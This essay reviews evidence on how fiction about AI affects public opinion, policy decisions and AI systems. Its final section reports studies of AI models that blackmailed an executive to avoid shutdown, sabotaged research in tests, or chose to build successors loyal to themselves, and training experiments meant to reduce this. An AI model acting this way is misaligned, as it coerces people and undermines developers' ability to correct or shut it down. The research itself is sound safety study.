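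Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment in the first round of the 2020 survey, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, some that it could "spell the end of humanity", some both statements and some neither. The researchers then varied the pictures. One group saw Apple's Siri logo and an Amazon speaker, another saw two real household robots, and a third saw Skynet's logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. The rest saw no picture.

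The film villains made no difference by themselves, and the statements made a small one. On a support scale from 0 to 4, people who read the hopeful statement scored 2.59 and people who read the alarming one scored 2.41, but neither group differed reliably from people who read no statement.

Combining words and pictures had more effect. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Siri and the speaker with the hopeful statement, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw Skynet and Ultron with the alarming one. This gap is about half a standard deviation, but it overstates the effect of the villains alone, because it compares the two most extreme of sixteen groups of roughly 120 people each, and those two groups saw different text as well as different pictures. Bingaman and colleagues think people may not have known what to conclude from the pictures without an accompanying statement.

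Showing people a full-length film is closer to real viewing than showing them a still picture of a robot such as Ultron. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Markus Appel and colleagues showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a control film, and took measurements at two points in time. Viewers of the robot film had a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are. People with a clearer idea tended to connect such robots more closely with themselves, and those who did so were more willing to buy or use one.

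The experiment tested only the first of these steps. The others are correlations between people's answers, and someone who already wanted a robot would probably also feel closer to the idea of one. So the film made humanoids easier to understand, but whether it made anyone want one is less certain.

Another experiment, *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), tested how people reacted to an actual robot. Robots that look almost human often make people uneasy, an effect called the uncanny valley. Martina Mara and Markus Appel had 75 people interact with Telenoid, a humanlike robot. Beforehand, some read a science fiction short story, some read a leaflet about the robot, and some read nothing. Those who read the story found Telenoid less eerie than the other two groups did, apparently because it seemed more human to them.

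The story's advantage over the leaflet suggests that it did something information alone did not. However, in larger collections of experiments on narrative persuasion, stories and plain messages with similar content had about the same effect. This experiment had only about 25 people in each group, so the result needs repeating. Even so, it is the best evidence in this area that fiction can change how people respond to a real technology, in this case by making them more comfortable with it.

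### Why the results point in different directions

Researchers disagree about which films portray robots negatively. Riek and colleagues class Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* as negative, while Brewer and colleagues list its robots among the helpful and heroic ones. Audiences disagree too. In Nader and colleagues' survey, 21% of respondents thought *2001* portrays AI positively, 19% thought it does so negatively and 46% saw a mixture, even though its AI, HAL, kills most of the crew. Opinion of the *Terminator* films leaned more clearly negative, with 35% calling their portrayal negative and 16% positive. A count of how many robot films somebody has seen may therefore combine films that pushed that person in opposite directions.

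The questions differ at least as much. Riek and colleagues asked about robots in general, Appel and colleagues about owning one, and Young and Carpenter about weapons that kill. A viewer who loved *WALL-E* and hated Skynet could consistently welcome a household robot and oppose an autonomous weapon. How the question is put also matters within a single subject. In Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a researcher replying to Carpenter reports that public support for autonomous weapons rises when the question presents them as more necessary. Changing the stated facts of the case had an effect that the phrase "killer robots" did not.

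Enthusiasts also seem to use fiction differently from other people. They know more examples and have thought about them more, so a reminder can bring an argument to mind as well as an image. This would explain why only the devoted fans in Young and Carpenter's experiment reacted to the reminder. But it doesn't predict which way fans will lean, and in Brewer and colleagues' survey they leaned towards AI or away from it depending on their other habits.

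### What the stories contain

The best-known research on AI in fiction is by Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and their colleagues at the University of Cambridge and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. According to Nader and colleagues, who summarise part of this work published in 2018, fiction tends to give AI a body and make it male or female. It also tends towards extremes. In some stories machines satisfy every human desire and free people from work, and in others they enslave or destroy humanity.

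Cave and colleagues report the view that public worry about nuclear power helped make it safer, and that similar pressure on AI developers might do some good. But a public that distrusts a technology may also stop listening to experts on it, which Cave and colleagues think has happened with climate research.

This work helps researchers decide which hopes and fears to ask about in surveys. But it mainly describes stories, so it can't show what audiences believe. Nader and colleagues' own survey provides a rough check. Only 16% of respondents thought of AI as mainly male or mainly female, although fiction usually makes it one or the other. The same share thought of it as having a body, while half said this depended on the context. About 19% thought AI could take over the world, and 7% thought it could feel emotions.

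Audiences evidently did not copy their beliefs from the screen. There is still some link, since 37% of the same people answered "robot", "android" or something similar when asked to describe AI in one word. People quickly think of a mechanical person, then discard that image when they have a moment to think.

In 2022, Brewer and colleagues looked for a count of how many stories portray robots and AI as friendly and how many as menacing, and found none. Writers on the subject generally assume that menacing portrayals dominate, but they have argued from selected examples.

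### Online videos

Almost all of this research is about films and television. Nader and colleagues left online storytelling out of their survey because they didn't think its effects were widespread yet. Brewer and colleagues asked how much people learned about technology from podcasts, documentaries, magazines and social media, and none of these predicted support for AI. This is the closest evidence on online creators, but it is indirect. Learning about technology on social media is different from watching a fictional story about a robot uprising, and people answered the survey in March 2020, before most of the current videos about AI existed.

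### Trust in science

Many things besides fiction also influence opinions about AI. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed World Values Survey interviews with 40,960 people in 24 countries, mostly conducted in 2024 and 2025. Among those who thought AI was either good or bad for humanity, 57% thought it was good. The best predictor of this answer was whether people believed that science and technology make the world better, and this belief was among the leading predictors in all 24 countries.

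The question about science was still far from decisive. Flanders and Nungsari measured how well their model could tell favourable people from unfavourable ones on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.77 with the question and 0.75 without it, because people's other answers, on subjects such as education, religion, institutions and the use of news and the internet, carried much of the same information. None of the predictors Flanders and Nungsari describe is about fiction.

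Brewer and colleagues measured both deference to scientific authority and science fiction viewing, which allows a more direct comparison. In March 2020, a one-step increase on a five-point scale of deference was associated with 0.27 points more support for AI. A one-step increase in how often people watched science fiction was associated with 0.04 points more, which could be due to chance.

Fiction may still have an indirect effect by helping to make people optimistic about science. Many astronomers believe this happened to them. The World Values Survey can't rule it out, since it records what people think of science but not how they formed those views.

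### Fiction and the real thing

More than a billion people now use AI, and most of the research on fiction's influence was done before they started. Riek and colleagues collected survey answers in 2010, and the two large American surveys took place in 2020. Santos and colleagues questioned people a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. No later study compares how much fiction influences people who use AI and people who don't.

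In the 2020 survey, according to the University of Delaware, almost half of Americans used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa. These users were particularly likely to support the development of AI, with 63% in favor, though people who like AI are also more likely to buy a smart speaker. Nader and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with the technology tended to be more optimistic about it, and suggest that everyday contact removes some of the mystery.

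If fiction mainly fills gaps in experience, it should now matter less for beliefs that people can check for themselves. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day doesn't need *Her* to know what that is like. The Telenoid experiment also suggests this, since a story can't prepare people for a first meeting they have already had. Far fewer people have met a humanoid robot than have used a chatbot, so stories can probably still influence what people expect of robots more than what they expect of chatbots.

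Using a chatbot every day to draft emails gives people little idea whether a much more capable system would obey its makers or start a war, so most people still have only arguments and stories to go on. Fiction could even become more influential on these questions as AI makes the stories seem less far-fetched, but this is speculation until someone repeats the surveys.

Using AI can also change people's minds about it only if they recognise it as AI. In 2020, 77% of Nader and colleagues' respondents counted self-driving cars as AI, although three-quarters had never come across one. Only 47% counted the systems that recommend films and products, which 42% used daily or weekly.

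## Has fiction changed what governments do?

Surveys of the public can miss fiction's effect on government, because a film that changes few people's minds may still influence a powerful official. A president alarmed by a film can order an inquiry within days. Officials also keep minutes, diaries and other dated documents, so historians can often establish what they were already doing before they saw or read the story.

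### *WarGames* and computer security

In the film *WarGames*, a teenager looking for new video games dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. It opened on 3 June 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it that weekend at Camp David, his country retreat. Most later accounts of what happened next are based on the journalist Fred Kaplan's reconstruction (Kaplan 2016). At a White House meeting with members of Congress, Reagan described the plot at length, then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" MEL Magazine's *How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* dates the question to 8 June. A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security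 of government computers and telecommunications.

Vessey's quick reply suggests that the problem was already well known. Nobody could inspect the armed forces' computers in a week, so he was presumably passing on what specialists had told him. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had described the weaknesses of shared computers in a 1967 paper, and he led a Defense Department study of them that came out in 1970. In 1981 the department set up a computer security centre at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In August 1983 the centre published its criteria for judging whether a computer was secure, which it had started work on well before the film.

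Ware also advised the writers of *WarGames*. His warnings had been available to the government for sixteen years before they reached the president through the film. As with Soddy, Wells and Szilard, the idea went from an expert to a storyteller and then to someone who could act on it.

The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 145* (1984) does not list the film among its reasons. It cites advances in microelectronics and the disappearing distinction between telecommunications and computer systems. Officials rarely cite films in security directives, so the omission would be expected even if the film had mattered. More significantly, NSDD-145 replaced a directive on protecting telecommunications that President Carter had issued in 1977, and some update would probably have come in the 1980s anyway.

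Congress was working on computer security too. Auditors told it in June 1985 that the directive was in line with the main recommendations of a House subcommittee, according to GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985). This isn't clearly independent evidence that the policy was coming, because the subcommittee's chairman, Dan Glickman, had shown about four minutes of *WarGames* at a hearing in September 1983. By then the press had also reported that Milwaukee teenagers had broken into real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear lab. A federal law against computer crime followed in 1984. The House report on the bill mentioned the film, but a senator had first proposed such a law in 1977.

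New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. I think that is right, as long as "influencing" refers to timing and attention. Reagan's question and the answer to it are on record, and the studies grew out of the question. The film did not supply the policy's content, which came largely from Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA. The most contentious part of his draft gave the agency authority over computers well beyond the military. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, objected to letting an intelligence agency oversee civilian systems, and after about three years a 1987 law took much of that authority away.

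### Reagan and *The Day After*

Four months after *WarGames*, Reagan watched *The Day After*, the television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, at Camp David. Many people believe the film helped bring about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Craig (2023) writes in *The Day After* that the events of that autumn, including Reagan's viewing of the film, "led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy".

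In his diary entry for 10 October 1983, Reagan called the film "very effective" and wrote that it had "left me greatly depressed". People who credit the film with the treaty tend to quote only this part, but Gizmodo prints the rest of the passage. Reagan could not say whether the film would help the "anti nukes". His own reaction was that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war. In another entry, two days before the broadcast, he called the film anti-nuclear propaganda and wrote that his administration would use it to argue for continuing its existing policy. Secretary of State Shultz made that argument on television straight after the broadcast.

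Reagan had already taken the positions the film is supposed to have given him. In November 1981 he proposed that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles, which is essentially what the 1987 treaty did. A February 1982 briefing on American war plans warned that a Soviet attack could kill up to 80 million Americans, according to History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified*. That April he said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". People sometimes take this line, which he later made famous, as evidence that he had changed.

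Historians have also become more willing to believe that Reagan really wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. One writer for War on the Rocks had doubted it but became convinced after twenty years of reading the records. In the minutes of a meeting in December 1984, Reagan gives the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons as his goal. This makes the film less important, because Reagan already hated nuclear weapons and didn't need a television drama to turn him against them.

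The events straight after the broadcast don't fit a reversal either. American missiles went to West Germany on schedule, and the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks three days later. Reagan did adopt a more conciliatory tone in a January 1984 speech, which is the best evidence for Craig's argument. But other frightening events may also have influenced him. The Soviet Union had shot down the Korean airliner, and a NATO exercise in November had alarmed some Soviet officials, who feared it might be cover for a real attack. Reagan's diary for 18 November records a briefing from Vessey and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, on what would happen in a nuclear war.

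Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the sequence of events the two men described in that briefing resembled the one in the film in several ways. The film plausibly gave him images to go with the military's numbers. It may have made the briefing more disturbing for him, but nobody can tell how much, and Craig lists the film as only one of several influences.

After January 1984 the link becomes very weak. The treaty needed a Soviet leader who would sign it, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not take power until March 1985. Until February 1987 he refused to agree on these missiles unless Reagan also limited his plan for defences in space. According to a popular story, Reagan sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram after the treaty saying that his film had played a part. Meyer has called the telegram a myth.

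### Invasion novels and the Secret Service Bureau

Stories about foreign plots were common in Edwardian Britain. *In Service of Empire*, an article in the CIA's journal, estimates that at least 300 spy novels came out between 1901 and 1914. In Erskine Childers's *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903), two yachtsmen in the North Sea discover a German plan to invade England. William Le Queux was less subtle and more prolific. His *The Invasion of 1910* ran in the *Daily Mail* in 1906, and the newspaper's owner had him reroute the German army through towns where the paper hoped to sell more copies. In 1909 Le Queux published *Spies of the Kaiser*, subtitled "Plotting the Downfall of England".

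In October 1909 the British government created the Secret Service Bureau. Its two halves later became MI5, which hunts spies at home, and MI6, which runs them abroad. Routledge, which publishes a modern edition of *Spies of the Kaiser*, says the novel played "a major part in the formation of MI5".

*Spies of the Kaiser* came out in the same year the Bureau was founded, so the book was newer than much of the evidence that led to the Bureau. The Independent's *Early secret agents* describes the secret meeting on 30 March 1909 at which a government sub-committee began to consider foreign espionage. The first witness, Colonel James Edmonds, who was in charge of military counter-intelligence, had received five reports of German spying in 1907, 47 in 1908 and 24 in the first three months of 1909. If fiction produced the reports from 1907 and 1908, it was the earlier invasion stories.

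Le Queux's fiction probably did produce some of the spy reports. A reader who has just finished a serial about German waiters with hidden maps is more likely to report a German waiter. Le Queux received letters from readers about suspicious foreigners and passed cases on to his friend Edmonds. Edmonds treated the growing number of reports as a sign of more spying, though it may have shown only that more people were looking for spies. The sub-committee concluded that Germany had an extensive espionage system in Britain, but the German navy ran only a small and not very competent network, and the army had none. Here fiction may have influenced what a government believed, which is a stronger effect than drawing attention to a real danger.

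Not everyone took the stories seriously. *On Their Majesties' Secret Service*, a 2014 thesis on British spy fiction, includes cartoons from 1908 and 1910 that make fun of German spies in Epping Forest. But the Bureau did not depend on convincing the public, because Edmonds only had to persuade a few ministers and officials in private.

Those ministers had other reasons to worry about Germany. In June 1907 a group led by Charles à Court Repington, the military correspondent of *The Times*, asked the leader of the opposition to support an official inquiry into the risk of a German attack (Hiley, 2009, *The Failure of British Espionage against Germany, 1907–1914*). The government had already examined the danger of invasion in 1903, when the concern was France. Parliament was in an uproar over the German navy's new battleships the month the sub-committee first met. Lord Roberts, a retired army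 commander who wanted a much larger army, backed Repington's campaign and had helped Le Queux plan *The Invasion of 1910*. The novel and the official inquiry were therefore partly products of the same campaign.

The sub-committee also had to decide how the army and navy should gather information abroad, a problem that did not come from fiction. Britain would very likely have set up some kind of foreign intelligence service before 1914 even without Le Queux. Fiction is more likely to have influenced the creation of the home section. The naval rivalry might have been enough to bring that about too, but without Le Queux, Edmonds would have had fewer reports to show the sub-committee.

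Fiction also influenced some spies. In 1910 a German court tried two British officers, Bernard Trench and Vivian Brandon, for surveying coastal defences in the area where Childers set *The Riddle of the Sands*. Brandon told the court that he had read the novel three times.

### The campaign against "killer robots"

Reagan and Edmonds each acted after encountering a particular story, so their cases can be dated. Fiction's influence is harder to date in the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, which involves many organisations and governments, because most of the people in them had grown up with *The Terminator*. Scholars of international relations often claim that popular culture influences world politics, but they have seldom observed directly whether it does. Charli Carpenter, whose survey experiment found that the phrase "killer robots" made little difference to public opinion, also studied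 the campaigners. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, she interviewed leading advocates and attended key campaign events as a participant.

Many of those scholars hold what she calls constitutive theories. On this view, a film supplies the terms in which people understand an issue, including what counts as a danger and what sounds absurd. It does not cause a policy the way Reagan's question caused a study. This is plausible here, because the diplomats are discussing machines that mostly do not exist yet. But the claim is hard to test, because all of them have seen the films.

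The people who built the campaign modeled it on the work behind the 1997 treaty that banned landmines, not on science fiction. Several of them, including the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, had worked on that treaty. Governments had also started to deal with the issue on their own. The Pentagon issued a policy on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, five months before the campaign began in London.

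Campaigners used science fiction freely for publicity. At the launch they brought a friendly robot to hand out leaflets near Parliament. When a new version of *RoboCop* came out in February 2014, Wareham wrote a post titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". In May she published another, "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", six days before governments held their first UN meeting on the subject. But in their formal demands they asked for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", a dry phrase that diplomats can put in a treaty without evoking science fiction films.

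They had good reason to keep the two vocabularies apart, because the films that attracted journalists also helped opponents. In February 2013 the law professor Gregory McNeal published a critique in *Forbes* titled "Fear and the Killer Robot Meme". Opponents who attribute the fear to a meme can avoid the argument about who is responsible when a machine kills a civilian. Reporters made this easier even when they meant no harm. On the first day of the UN meeting, a *Wall Street Journal* blog announced "Judgment Day" for killer robots, a reference to the second *Terminator* film.

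Nobody has identified a government that changed its position because of a film. Science fiction probably helped the campaign get attention and reduced its credibility somewhat, but no one has measured either effect.

### *Mission: Impossible* and the 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence. It required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government, and it gave federal agencies dozens of tasks. The Associated Press reported that he had recently watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine.

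Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with President Biden before Biden signed his 2023 executive order on AI. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes Reed as saying that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Reed was joking, but he was describing a president who was already worried, and he did not attribute any part of the order to the film. Two days later, an article in Fortune (2023) quoted the same sentence but said the Entity, the film's AI villain, had "helped inspire" Biden to sign, which goes further than anything Reed said on record.

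Work on the order was also well under way before the film came out in July 2023. That spring, Reed was developing the administration's AI strategy. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of him, describes how he invited the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris and two colleagues to the White House to talk about AI's dangers. Biden met civil society groups in San Francisco in June, and AI companies agreed to voluntary safety commitments in July. His cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings. Boak and O'Brien trace Biden's interest in labelling AI-generated content to fake pictures of himself and his dog, and to software that can copy a voice from three seconds of sound.

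The opening of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. The Entity would fall under the last of these. A later definition in the order covers AI models that could evade human control through deception, which is roughly what the Entity does. But researchers had been warning about this for years, and people like Harris had brought such warnings directly to the White House.

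Biden may have been a little more worried after the film, but any added worry had no visible effect on anything he signed. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025) describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and produce AI far more capable than any person. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on forecasting at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is a well-known blogger. The story has one ending in which the companies and countries keep racing and lose control of the AI, and another in which they slow down. The group wrote that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed to predict accurately.

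*AI 2027* is on the border between fiction and forecasting. It has a plot and an invented company, but its writers wanted readers to take the events as a serious possibility, so it is closer to Beckert's "fictional expectations" than to *WarGames*. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science".

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read *AI 2027*. In a May 2025 interview in Rome, *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*, he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had earlier interviewed Kokotajlo, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Douthat also asked whether the American government could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause as well. Fear of losing to a rival drives the disastrous ending of *AI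 2027*, and Vance gave that fear as a reason not to slow down. He may have read the story as a warning about China. He may also have opposed slowing down before he read it, since he told a conference in Paris in February 2025 that worrying about safety would not win the AI race.

Marcus makes a much larger claim in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, where he writes that the United States has built its "entire national policy" around the idea that human-level AI is imminent. He bases this partly on podcasts that he believes the White House listens to and partly on similarities between *AI 2027* and what people in Washington were saying. The dates don't support him very well. Trump ordered his officials to remove barriers to AI development in January 2025, before *AI 2027* existed. The plan they published in July was about building AI faster, which is what Kokotajlo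 and his co-authors were worried about. Washington could also have got the idea that powerful AI was close from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all said so in public.

By Marcus's account, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry in late 2025 when Kokotajlo gave later dates for the arrival of human-level AI. That suggests Krishnan had paid attention to the essay, though not that he had based a decision on it. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year and that its median estimates had been somewhat later. The complaint also looks premature now, because in September 2026 Kokotajlo estimated about a 50% chance that AI companies will have automated the whole research process by the end of 2028.

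The essay did help its authors get heard. Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced their next proposal, to delay superintelligence until 2040, by mentioning that Vance had read the essay. Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he presents himself as a former OpenAI forecaster. His main example was a recent attack by about a thousand AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He used fiction once, when he compared the limits on the outside investigation to looking into one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaurs.

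Axios reported in July that the Trump administration had "just" come around to the idea of AI safety. The report came fifteen months after *AI 2027*, and AI had become far more capable in that time. Officials who changed their minds could have been reacting to real events rather than to the scenario.

### One attentive official

A story seems most likely to affect a government when it reaches one person who can order others to look into the subject. *The Day After* barely changed public opinion on nuclear policy, but *WarGames* had its effect through one viewer, Reagan, who could ask the head of the armed forces a question and expect a reply. Edmonds had much less power, but his job was to tell ministers about spies.

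The official also needs an organisation that already knows something about the problem. Vessey could answer within a week because engineers had been studying it since the 1960s. Without that work, Reagan's question might have changed nothing. Fiction therefore mostly speeds up or publicises work that specialists have already begun. Edmonds's organisation was tiny and had little reliable information of its own, which is probably why stories could mislead it.

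One official's reaction to a film also matters less when more people have to agree. Reagan could sign NSDD-145 alone, but the INF Treaty needed Gorbachev's agreement, and a ban on autonomous weapons needs the agreement of dozens of governments, some of which are building such weapons.

An official's existing opinions largely determine how a story affects them. Reagan believed more strongly in deterrence after watching *The Day After*, and Vance still worried about falling behind China after reading *AI 2027*. Someone who uses a story to influence a government can perhaps choose which subject officials consider, but probably not what they conclude about it.

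These cases were also selected because the films seemed to affect policy. The Reagans watched about 360 films at Camp David in eight years, and people remember two of them for their effect on policy, one of which probably had little. Nobody has checked what Reagan did after watching the others, and historians are unlikely to notice when a president sees an alarming film and asks no questions about it.

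Legislatures work differently, because one member can do little alone. At a hearing in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, played a clip from *The Matrix* of the last humans fighting an army of machines. In the transcript of House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he calls this "nightmare scenario" a "wake-up call for Congress". He then said he was working on a bill to require that advanced AI be aligned with human values. Since he had already started on the bill, he was using the clip to persuade his colleagues.

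His colleagues responded mostly to things other than fiction. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* collects the most striking remarks from the hearing. One member raised an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed its developers, and another asked about the automation of AI research. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said that the day's testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of the members. Alarm spread much more widely in Congress in September 2026, and fiction was not the trigger then either. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) attributes the alarm to insiders at Anthropic who had warned that week that AI could end humanity.

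## Do stories about AI change how AI systems behave?

Krishnamoorthi's clip from *The Matrix* could affect a law only by persuading other members of Congress, but a story can affect an AI system without persuading anyone, because a language model learns by predicting text, including fiction. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of this learning, the model trains on novels, film summaries, fan fiction and arguments about whether Skynet could really happen. Afterwards it can continue almost any text. When somebody tells it that it is an AI and puts it in a difficult situation, its answer depends partly on what AIs do in similar situations in its training text.

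Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that AI systems behave badly partly because their training text describes AI systems behaving badly. A misaligned system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) took the name from a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner and ran the first controlled test of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*.

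The hypothesis covers all writing about AI, including news and AI safety research, so evidence for it is not necessarily evidence about fiction. Developers also continue training a model after pretraining, partly to make it behave well, and any effect has to persist through that training.

### Changing the training text

Tice and colleagues pretrained several versions of a model on about 550 billion tokens (words and parts of words), varying what the training text contained about AI. Each version had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That is small by current standards, but each version still cost about $35,000 to train.

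The researchers trained the baseline version on ordinary web text. For another version, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For the rest, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either badly or well. Other AI models wrote these documents in the style of research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

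The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published writing on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In that story an AI secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself, and in the matching question, an AI chooses between building a successor that follows its developers' goals and one that preserves its own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, but not those in the 1,503 drawn from textbooks.

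The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the questions based on articles. The last column is for models that had further training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | After pretraining | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text (baseline) | 45% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 21% |
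| Bad examples added only in about the last tenth | 67% | 42% |
| Bad examples added only at the very end | 74% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 9% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect. It carried over to the textbook questions, where misaligned answers fell from 40% to 6%. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them throughout raised the rate of misaligned answers by only six percentage points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions.

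After further training, the model that had seen bad examples throughout gave fewer misaligned answers than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behaviour early makes that behaviour easier to target in later training. They cite research in which models exposed to toxic text formed a clearer representation of it and ended up safer. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fit every result. Models that saw bad examples only late stayed worse than the baseline. The model that saw them throughout improved early in the last tenth of pretraining, while bad examples were still being added, and the researchers could not explain why. They trained each version only once, so chance may account for some of these results.

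Human-written stories about evil AI are scattered through the web text developers use for training, which is closer to adding bad examples throughout than at the end. It is hard to say from these figures whether the stories do lasting harm. The best evidence that they do is that the filtered model was still six points better than the baseline after further training.

But the filter removed much more than fiction. It rejected any document that mentioned HAL 9000, Skynet, OpenAI or large language models, and any that contained both a word such as "robot" and a word such as "kills". One rejected document was a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI. The filter removed about 9% of the pretraining text, and technical terms such as "machine learning" were among the most common triggers. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from removing science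 fiction and how much from removing safety research or news.

The test was also a simple choice between two answers. A model that chooses well may not act well when it has real tasks and tools, and models this small can't do such tasks. Two openly available models of similar size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, gave misaligned answers 8% and 13% of the time with the same instruction. Tice and colleagues had not added anything to these models' training text, so thorough standard training may work as well as adding synthetic documents.

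### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic tested its own and other companies' models in a fictional firm. Each model could read the firm's email, where it learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Anthropic has not seen this behaviour in real use.

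A year later, in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes of the behaviour. Safety training might have encouraged it by accident, training meant to make the model more capable might have done so, or safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Almost all the safety training had consisted of conversations with a user, but in the blackmail test the model was acting on its own with access to email.

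Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and continues it as an AI in such a story would. They changed the AI's name in a similar test, about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, presumably because safety training had linked good behaviour to that name. This supports the idea that the model falls back on its earlier expectations of AI, but it does not show where those expectations came from. They write that the model "most likely" learned them from science fiction, but they did not test this by training a model without science fiction.

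The researchers also tested whether better stories would improve the model's fallback behaviour. They had a model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misbehaviour on the tests. The comparison model was trained on neither the stories nor an equal amount of other text, so the result doesn't show that the good behaviour in the stories made the difference.

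The best-known result comes from a separate experiment, in which the training text combined a larger set of documents about the constitution with positive stories. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, but this doesn't show how much the stories contributed. In another comparison, the researchers added about 12,000 stories (some 30 million tokens) to the documents they already had. These stories showed an AI with good "mental health", for example one that sets boundaries and stays calm in difficult conversations. Adding them cut the rates of blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. This is the best evidence that stories have an effect of their own, although Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features matter, and that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work.

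They also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to about 1%. The blackmail figures come from a different set of experiments, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, but training on the advice took far less text than training on the stories.

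### What the press reported

In a post on X summarizing its research, Anthropic said it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail attempts was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That phrase covers research papers and newspaper articles as well as fiction, but many reporters took it to mean fiction. Leistner wrote in Euronews that the company had found the reason in "fictional stories online" (*Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*). Ars Technica ran the headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

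Neither the Euronews article nor The Next Web mentioned Anthropic's main diagnosis, the gap in safety training. The Next Web also described the remedy as stories in which AI characters face the same kind of trap and choose differently, but Anthropic's stories were about other things. Anthropic had trained some models on example transcripts of scenarios like that, and found that the improvement carried over poorly to other situations.

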